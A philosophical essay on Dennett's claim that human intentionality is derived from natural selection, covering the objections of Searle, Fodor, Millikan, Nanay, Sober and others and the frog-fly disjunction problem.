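1. What a state of the coin detector means depends on what the detector is for, and this depends on the people who make it or choose it. The meaning can change while the detector's insides stay the same.
2. If every artifact is like this, then even the sleeper's robot has only derived intentionality, however well it plans, learns and talks.
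3. Human beings stand to their genes as the robot stands to the sleeper. A process of design produced us, and our genes were the beneficiaries.
4. So if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.
5. Genes benefit from the design, but they cannot design anything. Natural selection does the designing, so our intentionality derives from natural selection.
6. Natural selection represents nothing, so it has left no record of its purposes for us to consult. Where two accounts of what a trait is for fit the evidence equally well, no further fact decides between them, and the same holds for what our thoughts mean.

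The last step depends on the indeterminacy of function, which is a dispute in its own right. The first five can stand without it.

The argument is aimed at people who accept step 2. Someone who thinks the robot could have original intentionality can reject the argument at that step, but has then given up the claim that artifacts only ever have derived meaning. Dennett would be happy with this result, because he thought the robot's planning was real and that the robot and its maker have the same kind of intentionality. He saw nothing second-rate about derived intentionality, and held that a memorized shopping list has no more meaning of its own than a written one.

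Dennett expected people to dislike two consequences of this view. If our thoughts are like the states of the coin detector, we have no special authority about what they mean, and their meaning could change without our noticing if we were moved to a different setting. There may also be cases where there is no truth about what we mean.

### The case for original meaning

Dennett's opponents hold different theories, but they share a simple and persuasive argument. Marks on paper mean nothing until someone reads them, and the same marks could mean anything people agreed on, but my thought that it is raining doesn't need a reader. If meaning always had to come from a reader, the reader's own thoughts would need another reader, and so on without end. So something must have meaning without borrowing it, and our own thoughts seem the obvious candidate.

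Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, held that the causal features of the brain produce intentionality, and that running a computer program is never enough to produce it. On this view, the brain's origin matters little. Natural selection also produced the stomach, but the stomach digests food because of its chemistry, and nobody would say that it borrows its digestion from natural selection. A follower of Searle can say that the brain produces meaning in much the same way.

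Fodor tried to explain, without relying on biology, how the word "horse" can mean *horse* when people sometimes say it on seeing a cow. He answered that mistakes depend on correct uses. Cows lead people to say "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still lead people to say it if cows never did. Dennett replied that this assumes what Fodor had to establish, namely that the word means *horse* and not *horse or similar-looking animal*. He thought Fodor would have to settle this either by looking inward or by asking what the mechanism is for, and Fodor wanted to avoid the second.

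Dretske had objected that computers have no access to what their symbols stand for. He wanted meanings to make a difference to the life of the creature that has them, and he looked to learning as their source. When Dennett described the sleeper's robot to him, Dretske answered that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it at the moment of its creation. This was a large concession, since it means that an artifact can have original intentionality as we do, and that the robot might acquire it after a few years of responding to its environment.

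Two more opponents accepted part of what Dennett said. Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, had himself argued that what a person thinks depends partly on the world outside his body. The coin detector is a simple example of this. But Burge also thought that beliefs have definite contents, and he saw no good reason to treat them as a useful fiction when psychology relies on them successfully. The philosopher and logician Saul Kripke observed that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, but he found it bizarre to say the same of us. He contrasted addition, or "plus", with "quus", an invented operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers and different ones for large numbers. Surely, he wrote, I know directly that I mean *plus*. Kripke wrote this while developing a reply to a sceptic on behalf of Ludwig Wittgenstein, so it may not be exactly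 his own view, but Dennett thought that nobody had expressed the underlying intuition more powerfully.

I think the best reply to Dennett combines Searle's point about causes with the distinction between what a thing exists for and what its states are about. A couple may have a child so that somebody will inherit the farm, but the child's thoughts do not get their meaning from that plan. Likewise, natural selection may explain why thinking creatures exist without being the source of their thoughts' meaning. To answer this, Dennett needs to claim that a state's meaning depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes, and that this scheme comes from natural selection. That is plausible for a sensation of thirst, but it is much harder to see how it settles what someone means by "horse" or "quus", since selection never favoured anyone for having those concepts in particular.

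### Where the chain of meanings ends

In Dennett's account, a map gets its meaning from its maker, and the maker's thoughts get theirs from natural selection. The chain ends there, because natural selection doesn't get its meaning from anywhere. It is "a blind and unrepresenting source" of our own power to represent things.

The regress arises because something must fix what a representation means, and if that thing is another representation, the same question arises again. Dennett's reply is that natural selection has no representations, so nothing in it needs an interpreter. It merely keeps some variants and loses others. He thought it could still be sensitive to reasons, because variants that meet a need leave more copies. It looks cleverer than it is because we mostly see the successes. Evolution may have produced all the bad designs as well, but those lineages have disappeared.

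Dennett also said that our intentionality comes from that of natural selection. This raises a difficulty, because most people would say that genes and selection have intentionality only metaphorically. Dennett himself asked, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He answered that natural selection's intentionality is as real as ours, but harder to notice because it works on such a different scale of time and size.

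There are two ways to understand this, and they lead to different conclusions. One is to treat "Mother Nature chose hearts for pumping" as a colourful way of saying that hearts spread because they pumped blood. The paraphrase is literally true, so our meanings would rest on a fact and the embarrassment would disappear. But then selection would have no meaning to pass on. A map gets its meaning from someone who already has something in mind, but our thoughts would have come from a process that had nothing in mind, so their meaning would not be derived "in just the same way".

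The other option is to hold that selection really is an intentional system, by the test Dennett applies to people and chess computers. Our intentionality then does come from something that already has it. But the test is undemanding, since Dennett allowed that a thermostat could pass, and whether selection passes it in an interesting way depends on how much the intentional stance lets biologists predict.

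Meaning could have arisen by small steps from processes that had none, just as the first people who spoke descended from ancestors who could not. This weakens the objection that a chain of meanings cannot end in something without meaning. But we do not say that the first speakers' language was *derived* from their ancestors, who had none. If meaning arose this way, it would be natural to say that it is original to the creatures in which it arose.

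*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to a later version of Dennett's essay, separates four claims he seems to make: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. The paper concludes that Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also conflict, because it makes no sense to say that humans have only one of the two kinds if there is no distinction between them.

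A sympathetic reader can reduce the conflict by taking the first two claims as conditional. Dennett wrote that *if* there is any original intentionality, natural selection "deserves the honor". On this reading, he is telling opponents like Searle that, by their own distinction between original and derived intentionality, human intentionality is derived. He leaves open whether anyone should draw the distinction at all.

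*Defending Non-Derived Content* makes a point that is harder to answer. Even if genes help to produce some innate representations, the genes do not use them. A map is about Paris for the people who use it to find their way. I use signals from my inner ear to sense which way up I am, but my genes do not use those signals, even though they benefit if I do not fall over. So the clearest cases of derived meaning involve a user who understands the meaning, and natural selection involves no such user.

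### The enzyme that corrects errors

Dennett's most detailed argument for attributing intentions to selection itself comes from biochemistry. Cells build proteins out of amino acids, and each kind of amino acid has an enzyme, called a synthetase, that attaches it to a carrier molecule. The amino acids isoleucine and valine are nearly identical, so the enzyme for isoleucine sometimes picks up valine instead. Valine gets through only about once in 3,000 times, because the enzyme breaks down most of the wrong products before they can do harm. In a standard textbook, the biochemist Lubert Stryer wrote that the enzyme "corrects its own errors" and asked how it avoids destroying "the desired intermediate".

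The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg quoted these passages and asked whether the enzyme really has desires. He used the substitution test described earlier, in which a sentence about someone's beliefs or desires can become false when we replace one name for a thing with another. A proofreader who corrects a misprint sees it as a misprint. If she scratches out a misprinted word because she mistook it for a smudge, she has removed a misprint without correcting it. This distinction doesn't apply to the enzyme, which breaks down molecules that fit a certain site. Valine is small enough to fit, while isoleucine is too big. What we say about the enzyme stays true whether we call what it removes "the valine", "the smaller molecule" or "the error".

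Dennett accepted this about the enzyme, but said that the missing feature reappears at the level of natural selection. The enzyme has no concept of error, but it has its editing site only because the things that the site removes are errors. If valine had done no harm in isoleucine's place, selection would not have favoured a site that removes it. So it is true that selection favoured the removal of errors, but false that it favoured the removal of small molecules as such, even though these are the same molecules. Dennett treated the broken-wing display similarly, attributing the reason for it to the process that shaped the bird, not to the bird.

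Dennett is right that the explanation has to mention errors. But as we saw with "necessarily", substitution can fail where no mind is involved, and it also fails in ordinary causal explanations. Suppose a bridge collapsed because the lorry on it weighed forty tonnes, and the lorry was also blue. The forty-tonne lorry is the blue lorry, yet it is false that the bridge collapsed because the lorry was blue. This does not mean that the bridge recognised the weight. A statement of what selection favoured something for is the same kind of explanation.

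A better argument would start from what the enzyme has in common with other, quite different molecules in cells that also remove copying errors from DNA. A purely chemical account describes each mechanism separately, and what unites them is that they all correct errors. This meets Bennett's condition for talk of wanting, that it should bring together behaviours that nothing else unites. It gives us a good reason to speak of purposes in biology. Dennett and his critics next disagree about whether it also gives us a reason to speak of recognition, or of a chooser.

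### The price of plain language

Dennett conceded that "we can describe all processes of natural selection without appeal to such intentional language," but he thought the descriptions would be extremely cumbersome and full of unwanted detail, and would not generalise from one case to another. They would also leave out a pattern that lets us predict things and say what would have happened in different circumstances.

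Vending machines illustrate his point. The springs and magnets in each machine presumably explain how it works and what would fool it. Two machines that both detect coins may work so differently that they share no such explanation. We can also see that a machine detects coins long before we know how, so we know what an account of its workings has to explain. Dennett added that we need descriptions of what a mechanism does even after we know how it works. A mechanism is only good or bad at doing something, so without these descriptions we could not say how good a bargain Mother Nature had struck.

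Dennett is therefore claiming that it is useful to speak of Mother Nature's intentions. A biologist who refuses to do so can still state every fact about how selection works, but will take longer and have trouble saying what different cases have in common. Dennett also warned biologists that there was "no stable intermediate position", because he thought anyone who says that eyes are for seeing has already accepted that selection discriminates between reasons.

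The American philosopher Ruth Millikan holds such an intermediate position. She agrees with Dennett that we are products of natural selection and that this matters for what our thoughts mean, and Dennett counted her as an ally. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, quotes his passage about what biologists would lose by giving up this way of talking and answers, "Not quite". She argues that they would miss most of the important patterns if they gave up all talk of functions and purposes, but would lose nothing by giving up talk of nature's beliefs and reasonings, because nothing in natural selection resembles a belief or an inference.

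She says we could force such talk onto every case, for example by saying that Nature wanted her creature to see, believed that a certain arrangement of lenses would let it see, and so made an eye, but the belief adds nothing to the explanation. Beliefs matter when we explain what people do because the same desire leads to different actions in people who believe different things. A woman who wants to catch the noon train but thinks it leaves at one will miss it. But we never explain a bad design by saying that natural selection wanted the right thing and was misinformed.

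Millikan also points out that the design stance covers both predicting from how a thing is supposed to work and predicting from what it is supposed to do. Dennett sometimes writes as if we must know how a thing is supposed to work to predict it from its design. But if I know only that the object over my head is a smoke alarm, I can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, though I have no idea what is inside it. This matters because Dennett compares intentional language with a description full of mechanical detail, which is certainly longer. Yet "the editing site is there to remove errors" is just as short as "Mother Nature wanted the errors removed", and it generalises just as well.

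Millikan reverses the order of the two stances. She argues that when we predict what an animal will do by treating it as rational, we rely on its having a certain design. If you saw one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it looked like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would not expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm unless you thought somebody had drawn a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions by an animal give us no reason to expect more unless we assume that something shaped the animal to behave sensibly, as natural selection does.

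Dennett called the intentional stance a limiting case of the design stance, in which we assume only that the design is the best possible. Millikan replies that a good design need not be a rational one. Tortoises are not clever, but they have outlasted nearly every other large land animal by growing shells and pulling in their heads. Selection favours rationality in some animals because it is an excellent way to survive without a strong shell or large jaws.

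I think Millikan is right about what biology needs. In his rationales for eye spots, cuckoo chicks and editing enzymes, Dennett describes what the trait does and why that helps its bearer. None of them needs a premise about what Mother Nature believed. What remains of Dennett's position is that imagining a designer's choice can make a rationale easier to find, even if the rationale itself includes no designer.

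### Nanay's objection

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, the philosopher Bence Nanay (2006) directly attacks the comparison between people and computers. He grants for the sake of argument that programmers have plans and natural selection does not. He thinks Dennett can accept that difference so long as selection explains our intentionality the way a programmer explains a computer's. Nanay argues that selection does not explain it that way, for two reasons.

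The first concerns what natural selection can explain. Sober had argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has a son and a daughter, and only the daughter has a new and useful trait. The son dies young, while the daughter survives and passes the trait on to her own daughter. According to Sober, the granddaughter has the trait because a mutation produced it in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death made no difference to whether she has it. If Sober is right, selection does not explain why any individual has the traits it has, and so does not explain why you or I can think.

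We met this point when comparing selection to an orchestra's audition. As Nanay notes, Dennett can reply that he needs only to explain why intentionality is common in the human population, and selection can do that. But Nanay thinks the claim that selection only eliminates still threatens Dennett's view, because a process that only removes things does not seem to design anything.

The philosopher Karen Neander replied to Sober that selection can do more when it is cumulative, with later changes building on earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that an organ needs two mutations, and that once an animal has the first, each birth has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the second. If ten animals in each generation are born with the first mutation, the second should appear with it about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has spread the first mutation until a million animals in each generation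 are born with it, the second should appear about once per generation. Selection has made the combination far more likely to arise, even though it produced neither mutation, and this is much closer to designing than just removing the losers would be.

So the first objection does not refute Dennett. Nanay claims only that Dennett's argument rests on a disputed thesis, and Nanay himself had defended the view that cumulative selection can explain adaptation when resources are limited.

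His second objection grants the disputed thesis. For our intentionality to be derived from natural selection, selection must do more than help explain it. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived from that. A programmer's work, by contrast, is enough to explain what a computer is supposed to do. Similarly, the makers' design is enough to explain why a corkscrew's function is to open bottles, even if nobody ever manages to use it properly. For Dennett's comparison to work, selection would likewise have to be enough to fix the functions of our minds.

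Nanay argues that there is a gap here. A designer makes a corkscrew, or a type of corkscrew, for a purpose, and that very thing or type has the function. But natural selection never favoured my heart. It favoured the hearts of my ancestors for pumping blood, and my heart has the same function only if it belongs to the same type as theirs. What puts them in the same type? He considers three answers:

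- **Function.** Hearts are the things whose function is to pump blood. Biologists and philosophers often say this, but Dennett can't, because he is trying to explain where the function comes from.
- **Form.** Hearts are the things with a certain shape and structure. But a fish's heart has one auricle and a frog's has two, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.
- **Descent.** Two organs belong to the same type if the genes behind them are copies of the same earlier genes. But an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related in this way, and they are not the same type of trait. If we count only *recent* ancestors, we have to say how recent, and Nanay thinks that we can do this only by asking when the function changed. That brings us back to the first answer.

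I do not think the dilemma is fatal. We can trace the eagle's wing back through its line of descent and ask at each stage which effects helped its bearers leave more offspring. For a long way back, one answer is flight. Much further back, it is walking. The wing has the function of flying because that is what it was selected for in the recent part of its history. At each stage we asked only about causes and offspring, so we never had to decide that the wing and the foreleg belong to the same type. The boundary between "recent" and "ancient" may be vague, but that does not make the account circular.

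If Nanay's objection worked, it would count against both Dennett's claim about minds and the common account of function, including Millikan's version. On that account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because selection favoured them for it. This account relies on the same link between ancestors and descendants as Dennett's claim.

Even so, his remark about the shirt identifies a weakness. The fact that something outside us explains why we can think does not show that our thoughts borrow their meaning from it. Dennett's examples make this easy to miss, because the detector and the robot get their meaning from the franchise-holder in Panama and the sleeper in the capsule, who both know what they want. I think Nanay was too easy on Dennett when he set this difference aside, since knowing what one wants is the clearest way a programmer differs from natural selection.

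Nanay acknowledges that his argument does not show that computers cannot think, or that their intentionality is different from ours. Dennett's comparison was meant to settle the matter without examining how particular machines work, since if we are artifacts too, being an artifact cannot make a machine's intentionality different from ours. If the comparison fails, we have to examine a machine to find out whether its states are about anything.

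## Can natural selection favour a trait for one reason rather than another?

Dennett held that our thoughts are only as definite as the functions that natural selection has given us, and that some functions are not definite. Philosophers have mostly debated this using the example of frogs. In 1959 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond strongly when a small dark object moves across its field of view. The frog flicks out its tongue at such objects and usually catches a fly, but it may also swallow a small lead pellet tossed past it.

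The frog seems to have made a mistake, but whether and where it did depends on what the signal from its eye means. If the signal means that a fly is coming, it is false. If it means only that a dark patch is moving across the retina, the signal is true, and the mistake happens later, when the brain treats the patch as food. If it means "a fly, or a pellet, or anything else that triggers this signal", there is no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the last reading avoids error by joining alternatives with "or". If we could always read signals this way, no animal could ever be wrong about anything, and it would be hard to see what we meant by saying that its signals were about the world.

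An obvious way to choose between the readings is to ask what selection favoured the detector for.

### Why past success does not settle it

Imagine a pond in which every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Some of its frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. Others can tell a fly from a pellet and snap only at flies. The rest do not snap, and they starve. Both kinds of snapper catch the same flies. Selection explains why the pond is full of snappers, but if the two kinds leave equal numbers of offspring, it has not favoured one over the other. A complete record of every snap, meal and tadpole would fit "selected for catching flies" and "selected for catching small dark things" equally well.

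Suppose that a fly is worth one unit of food, that swallowing a pellet uses up one unit, and that the discerning snapper's better eyes use two units for every hundred dark specks that pass. With no pellets in the pond, a plain snapper gains 100 units from a hundred specks and a discerning one gains 98, so the plain snappers spread. If five of the hundred specks are pellets, the plain snapper gets 95 − 5 = 90 and the discerning one gets 95 − 2 = 93, so the discerning snappers spread. Selection can respond to the difference between flies and pellets only where there are pellets. Where pellets are rare, it favours the plain snapper's eyes, although their only benefit is catching flies.

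So we can't infer what a detector is for from what sets it off. Dennett illustrated the point with a suggestion by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to human beings, have special wiring that responds to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer, so the signal may mean, roughly, that someone is looking at you. A fish with this wiring will sometimes flee from a harmless pattern, but it may do better than a fish whose more accurate detector works too slowly.

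### "No text to be interpreted"

We can ask the owner of a coin detector what it is for, but a frog has no owner. Dennett concluded that when we try to read Mother Nature's mind, "there is no text to be interpreted". The function of a part is often obvious, but where the facts support two interpretations equally well, he held that neither is the true one. We may call the frog's detector a fly detector because that makes good sense of its benefits and drawbacks, but someone who prefers "detector of small dark things" has not missed any fact.

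Dennett extended to words what he had said about Jones and the schmorses. Suppose a tribe has a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a different gas that also burns, and they call it "glug". They are wrong if the word means *methane*, but right if it means something like *gas that burns*. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used cases like this to argue that the world outside our heads helps to fix what our words mean. Dennett thought there was no fact about which of the two "glug" meant until somebody taught the tribe some chemistry.

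Dennett's main biological example was the panda's thumb, which Stephen Jay Gould had made famous. Giant pandas grip bamboo with what looks like a thumb but is an enlarged wrist bone. Gould took it as evidence that evolution tinkers with whatever is available, unlike an ideal engineer. Darwin had compared such cases to a machine that a man builds for some purpose out of old wheels, springs and pulleys, and thought we could still say that every part was there for that purpose. Dennett agreed that we know what the thumb is for because we can see how well it does its job. But he added that Mother Nature never commits herself to any function, and that the thumb "was no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb".

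The panda example gives this conclusion little support. For a long time selection preserved the bone for what it did in the wrist, and later it favoured larger bones because they helped pandas to grip. As Millikan points out, past selection for one function does not stop a trait from undergoing selection for another. There may have been a period when the bone did both jobs. But the question of what the bone was selected for still has an answer at each date, even though the answer changed over time.

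Dennett's better argument was that a text would not settle the matter either. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. Knowing exactly what the maker intended tells us little about what the object will be good for. Dennett compared this to literary criticism, where many critics refuse to settle a poem's meaning by asking the poet. He concluded that we should judge function by what a thing does well, and give less weight to the history of its design.

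This is sensible advice for someone deciding what to do with the paperweight. But it doesn't fit the free-floating rationale well, because a rationale is supposed to explain why a trait exists. How well a frog's eye works today can be evidence for such an explanation, but whether the explanation is true depends only on the past.

### Millikan on where the uncertainty stops

Millikan accepts that functions can be indeterminate, but she thinks this happens less often than Dennett suggests, and for different reasons. She begins by distinguishing what happened in the past from our evidence of it. Biologists have suggested that the plates on a stegosaurus's back shed heat, and also that they attracted mates. We may never be able to tell from the fossils which is right. But animals with larger plates either did or did not leave more offspring because they kept cooler, whether or not the evidence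 survives.

Dennett's belief in indeterminacy owed much to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider knows. Quine argued that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do, yet disagree about what they mean. A manual that translates one word oddly can compensate by translating other words differently. This depends on the meanings of words being connected to one another. Millikan replies that natural selection draws no inferences and so has no such network of meanings. On her view, nobody can defend an odd reading of what the frog's eye is for by attributing different beliefs to Nature, so any indeterminacy about the eye's purpose is confined to the eye.

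Dennett could point to a closer biological parallel to Quine's network. Selection acts on whole animals, since a frog lives or dies with all its parts. Some biologists have argued from this that one could assign a different job to one part, adjust the jobs of the others, and still account for the fitness of the whole. Millikan grants that selection depends only on whether an organism gets to the next generation, never on how. But she answers that selection usually produces many interlocking parts, each working on definite principles, and that over evolutionary history particular parts have often become steadily better at particular roles. A long series of improvements in the lens of an eye would be hard to explain except by what lenses do for sight.

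She allows for several kinds of local indeterminacy. A trait may be a compromise, like the peacock's tail, whose size and shape have to suit both flying and attracting a mate. Selection may push in one direction during an ice age and in another when the climate warms. A brain signal may have spread because it carried two slightly different pieces of information that the animal needed for two purposes, and its content would then be equivocal between those two pieces of information.

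Millikan thinks the frog's signal is vague rather than equivocal. It does not mean "little black speck here now" or "shadow crossing the retina", because being black and casting a shadow play no part in explaining how a flick of the tongue leads to more frogs. The flick does so because the tongue brings back something the frog can use. We could describe this as a fly, as food for a frog or as certain kinds of protein. All three descriptions belong to the explanation, at different levels of detail, and she thinks no principle picks out one of them. On her account, snapping at the pellet is a mistake under all three, so we can say that the frog was wrong without being able to say precisely what it was wrong about.

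### Selection for as a fact about causes

Sober treats the question of what selection favoured a trait for as a question about causes, and his definition mentions no chooser. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), he adds that standard biology allows a trait to spread without causing anything useful. A gene may have two effects, only one of them useful, or a harmful gene may spread because it is close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

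With Sober's toy, we could find out which property determined the outcome by changing one and keeping the other. Biologists can do the same when two genes always occur together, by disabling one gene, then the other, then both, and seeing how the animals fare. In principle they could muffle a heart without stopping it from pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise. Sober notes that scientists have minds and natural selection does not, but scientists' experiments reveal causes that were operating before anyone looked.

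The same method works fairly well on the frog. An experimenter could stock one pond with pale flies and another with dark pellets. Frogs that caught the flies would do well, and frogs that swallowed the pellets would not. So the food in flies, not their darkness, made catching them worthwhile. This holds even if every fly in the frog's history was dark, because two properties can always occur together although only one of them feeds the frog.

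Darkness also had a causal role in the selection of the frog's detector. A dark moving patch set off the signal, the signal set off the tongue, and the tongue brought in food. Selection favoured a detector that fires at small dark moving things because such things were usually food. This leaves open whether the signal's meaning comes from what sets it off or from the benefit of acting on it. Millikan chooses the benefit for good reasons, but those reasons concern how signals work, and a complete history of selection in frogs would not supply them.

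The causal definition also does not imply that selection favoured plain snappers over discerning ones in a pond without pellets. If the two kinds do equally well in that pond, there is no advantage for a trait to cause. That they do equally well is itself a fact about selection, so there is no open question for an appeal to Mother Nature to settle.

### Fodor's attack

Jerry Fodor drew a much more radical conclusion. His quarrel with Dennett became public after Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which based both purpose in nature and the meaning of thoughts on adaptation. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), Fodor argued that the evidence for Dennett's claims about the evolution of the mind was weak, and that the intentionality of minds is in any case quite different from anything adaptation provides. Dennett replied the same year in *Granny versus Mother Nature* that Fodor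 was blind to "the chief beauty of Darwin's vision", which can explain how meaning arises from the meaningless by small steps, just as life arises from the lifeless.

A later paper, *Darwin's Algorithm, Natural Selective History, and Intentionality Naturalized* (2001), traced much of the disagreement to different ideas of what the theory of natural selection includes and what a theory of intentionality should explain. It concluded that, by the standards of his own project, each man had misjudged how natural selection bears on the question.

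In *Against Darwinism* (2008), Fodor answers Dennett's Mother Nature with Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have the most elaborate roots, so choosing the most valuable plants also means choosing those roots. But she is selecting for price, not roots, because price is what she has in mind. If plants with short roots began to sell better, she would keep those. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so Fodor asks what could make it true that frogs were selected for snapping at flies and not for snapping at flies-or-pellets.

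His argument runs as follows:

1. To explain why a population has the traits it has, a theory of natural selection must say what selection favoured the traits for.
2. Where two traits have always occurred together, this depends on which of them would have spread if they had come apart.
3. Only two things could settle that: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
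4. Natural selection is not an agent.
5. There are no laws about which traits win.
6. So the theory of natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they have.

Fodor dismisses Mother Nature as a fiction, arguing that "fictions can't select things, however hard they try". He notes that nobody feels the need for a Granny Gravity who prefers falling objects to accelerate at thirty-two feet per second squared.

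He discusses laws at greater length. A law about a kind of thing should hold of that kind in general, or at least when nothing interferes. But whether a trait helps its bearer depends on everything around it. Being green hides an animal on a green background, though it may hide it from mates as well as predators. Large and small animals both exist in vast numbers, so neither "large beats small" nor "small beats large" looks like the underlying law. Also, whole animals compete rather than single traits, and the other differences between them can't be held fixed in nature as they can in a laboratory.

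Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed this argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They accepted common descent, and both were atheists. They thought biologists could tell the history of each lineage but could not have a general theory of adaptation.

A further argument concerns minds. Jack goes up a hill to fetch water, falls and breaks his crown, which lowers his fitness. We can see that he didn't intend to fall. But selection works only through what happens to Jack, so it affects intentions with different contents in the same way if they lead to the same outcomes. Fodor gives the example of creatures that really care about their children and creatures that care only about spreading their genes. If both behave alike, he asks, what could make it true that selection favoured one and not the other?

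### The replies

Sober accepts that natural selection is mindless and that claims about "selection for" imply something about what would have happened in other circumstances. He rejects Fodor's view of laws, arguing that the gravitational pull on the Earth depends on the mass and distance of the sun, the moon and every star, but there is still a law of gravity, with many values to fill in.

He also offers an example of a law about selection, from the biologist R. A. Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose each offspring has one mother and one father, mating is random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a population of 60 males and 40 females produces 120 young, the average male has two and the average female has three. A parent who produces only daughters can therefore expect 50% more grandchildren than one who produces only sons. Whenever males outnumber females, selection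 favours producing daughters. This is the kind of generalisation Fodor asked for, because it covers any population that meets the conditions, including populations that have never existed.

One could object that a model like Fisher's is mathematics, not a law of nature. Sober agrees that such models, once carefully stated, are true by reasoning alone. But if they can settle what selection favours, as Fodor wanted laws to do, his claim that no laws can do so is false. If he insists that laws must rest on observation, then he was wrong to say that only an agent or a law could settle it.

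Fodor's own historical example also counts against him. He and Piattelli-Palmarini say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge, and that this can be true even though there are no laws about mud or battles as such. Sober asks why the claim that hearts spread because they pumped blood cannot be true in the same way.

They also object to Sober's example of a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through holes. A cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles, whereas a prospector panning for gold wants the largest, so what a sieve sorts for seems to depend on who is using it. Sober agrees that somebody has to decide whether falling through counts as winning. But the toy sorts by size and not by colour either way, and in natural selection nobody has to decide what counts as winning, because winning is surviving and reproducing.

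Fodor had come close to conceding the point. In a long note in *Against Darwinism*, he considers a similar sorting device and allows that its structure settles which objects would have gone through, without any law of selection or anyone's intentions. He argues that this doesn't help the Darwinian, because natural selection involves competition and the device would work the same way with a single marble in it. But competition only determines how far a successful trait spreads. A frog's stomach would get food from a fly and none from a pellet even if there were only one frog in the pond. So if a sorting device's structure can settle what it sorts by, the way a stomach works can settle what feeds the frog.

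Granny's example also helps Fodor less than it seems to. Suppose she wants zinnias that sell, wrongly believes that tall ones sell best, and keeps the tall ones. She is thinking about price, but some of her zinnias reproduce because they are tall. By Sober's definition there is selection for height in her garden, whatever she intends. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related point in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, an exchange with Fodor, describing breeding as a special case of ordinary natural selection. A dog's chances of reproducing depend on the tastes of breeders, as a wild animal's may depend on the tastes of predators. Fodor complained there that people kept lecturing him about adaptation and that nobody would answer his argument.

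Dennett was not at his best in his exchange with Fodor, part of which the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2007) reproduced. He suggested that Fodor resisted a science of the mind because he feared that it would leave no room for values. Fodor replied that he found it increasingly hard to tell Dennett's arguments from his rhetoric. Fodor had a point, since diagnosing someone's motives does not show which step of his reasoning is wrong.

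Dennett had never claimed that Mother Nature is an agent whose intentions settle anything, and he agreed with Fodor that nothing in selection decides between readings that fit equally well. Fodor was sure that our thoughts have definite meanings and concluded that those meanings cannot come from selection, whereas Dennett was sure that they do come from selection and concluded that they are not always definite. If Sober and Millikan are right, both men exaggerated how much selection leaves undecided. The case of creatures that care about their children and creatures that care only about their genes remains hard, because Sober's definition can separate the two only if the difference between them sometimes affects what they do.

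### Ringen's dilemma

The philosopher Jon Ringen agreed with Sober that biologists can say what selection favoured a trait for without treating the process as a mind. He then asked Dennett to choose between two sides. The neo-Darwinians explain apparent purposes by a mechanical process of selection or explain them away. The other side believes, as Aristotle did, that some things really act for the sake of a goal, in a way no mechanical account captures. Ringen placed Bennett on this second side, which Dennett thought unfair because Bennett's position was more nuanced.

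Bennett argues that we can discover an animal's goals, and its mistakes, by studying its behaviour, without asking how it evolved. He imagines an animal that catches flies and now and then catches a fly-sized bit of bark. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong. We could also say that it thinks "fly" when it gets a fly and "bark" when it gets bark, or that it always thinks "fly or bark", or always "something small and dark". Only the first description includes a mistake, and Dennett relied on evolution to justify choosing it. Bennett suggests looking at what else the animal does. If it gets flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, then eating flies is one of its standing goals, and it was wrong when it caught the bark.

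A real frog does badly on Bennett's test. Lettvin and his colleagues reported that a frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move. It seems to have one way of getting flies and no interest in flies it cannot get that way. Bennett would probably say that we do not need to attribute beliefs to the frog to explain its snapping. If so, we do not need to decide what the frog believed about the pellet, provided we can find mistakes in animals with more varied behaviour.

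Bennett also remarks that people attributed beliefs and desires to animals, and to each other, long before anyone had thought of natural selection. He thinks evolution's role is instead to give us confidence in our predictions. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim and climb for food, and it now has to dig for it. We have reason to expect it to dig if its ancestors passed on a collection of mechanisms because each of them helped to get food, or if the animal itself learned what works. Either would make it more than a coincidence that its behaviour so often gets it food, so Bennett bases intentionality on either evolution or learning.

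Dennett saw that if Ringen and Bennett were both right, he would have no position left, because theories of evolution and of intentions could each do without the other. He replied that both fields use the same kind of explanation, which always involves idealising. A biologist trying to separate real cases of selection for a trait from accidents and a psychologist trying to say exactly which situations count as chances to get food both face practical difficulties that never fully go away. Both have to resort to asking what would make sense. He thought purposes were more real than Ringen's neo-Darwinians claimed, but less real than an Aristotelian would want.

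The practical difficulties are real, but arguing from them to Dennett's conclusion repeats the move that Millikan objected to. Biologists have to guess what made sense to find out what caused a trait to spread, but this does not show that the cause depends on what makes sense to them. Detectives also imagine what a sensible burglar would do, but what they imagine doesn't change how the burglary happened.

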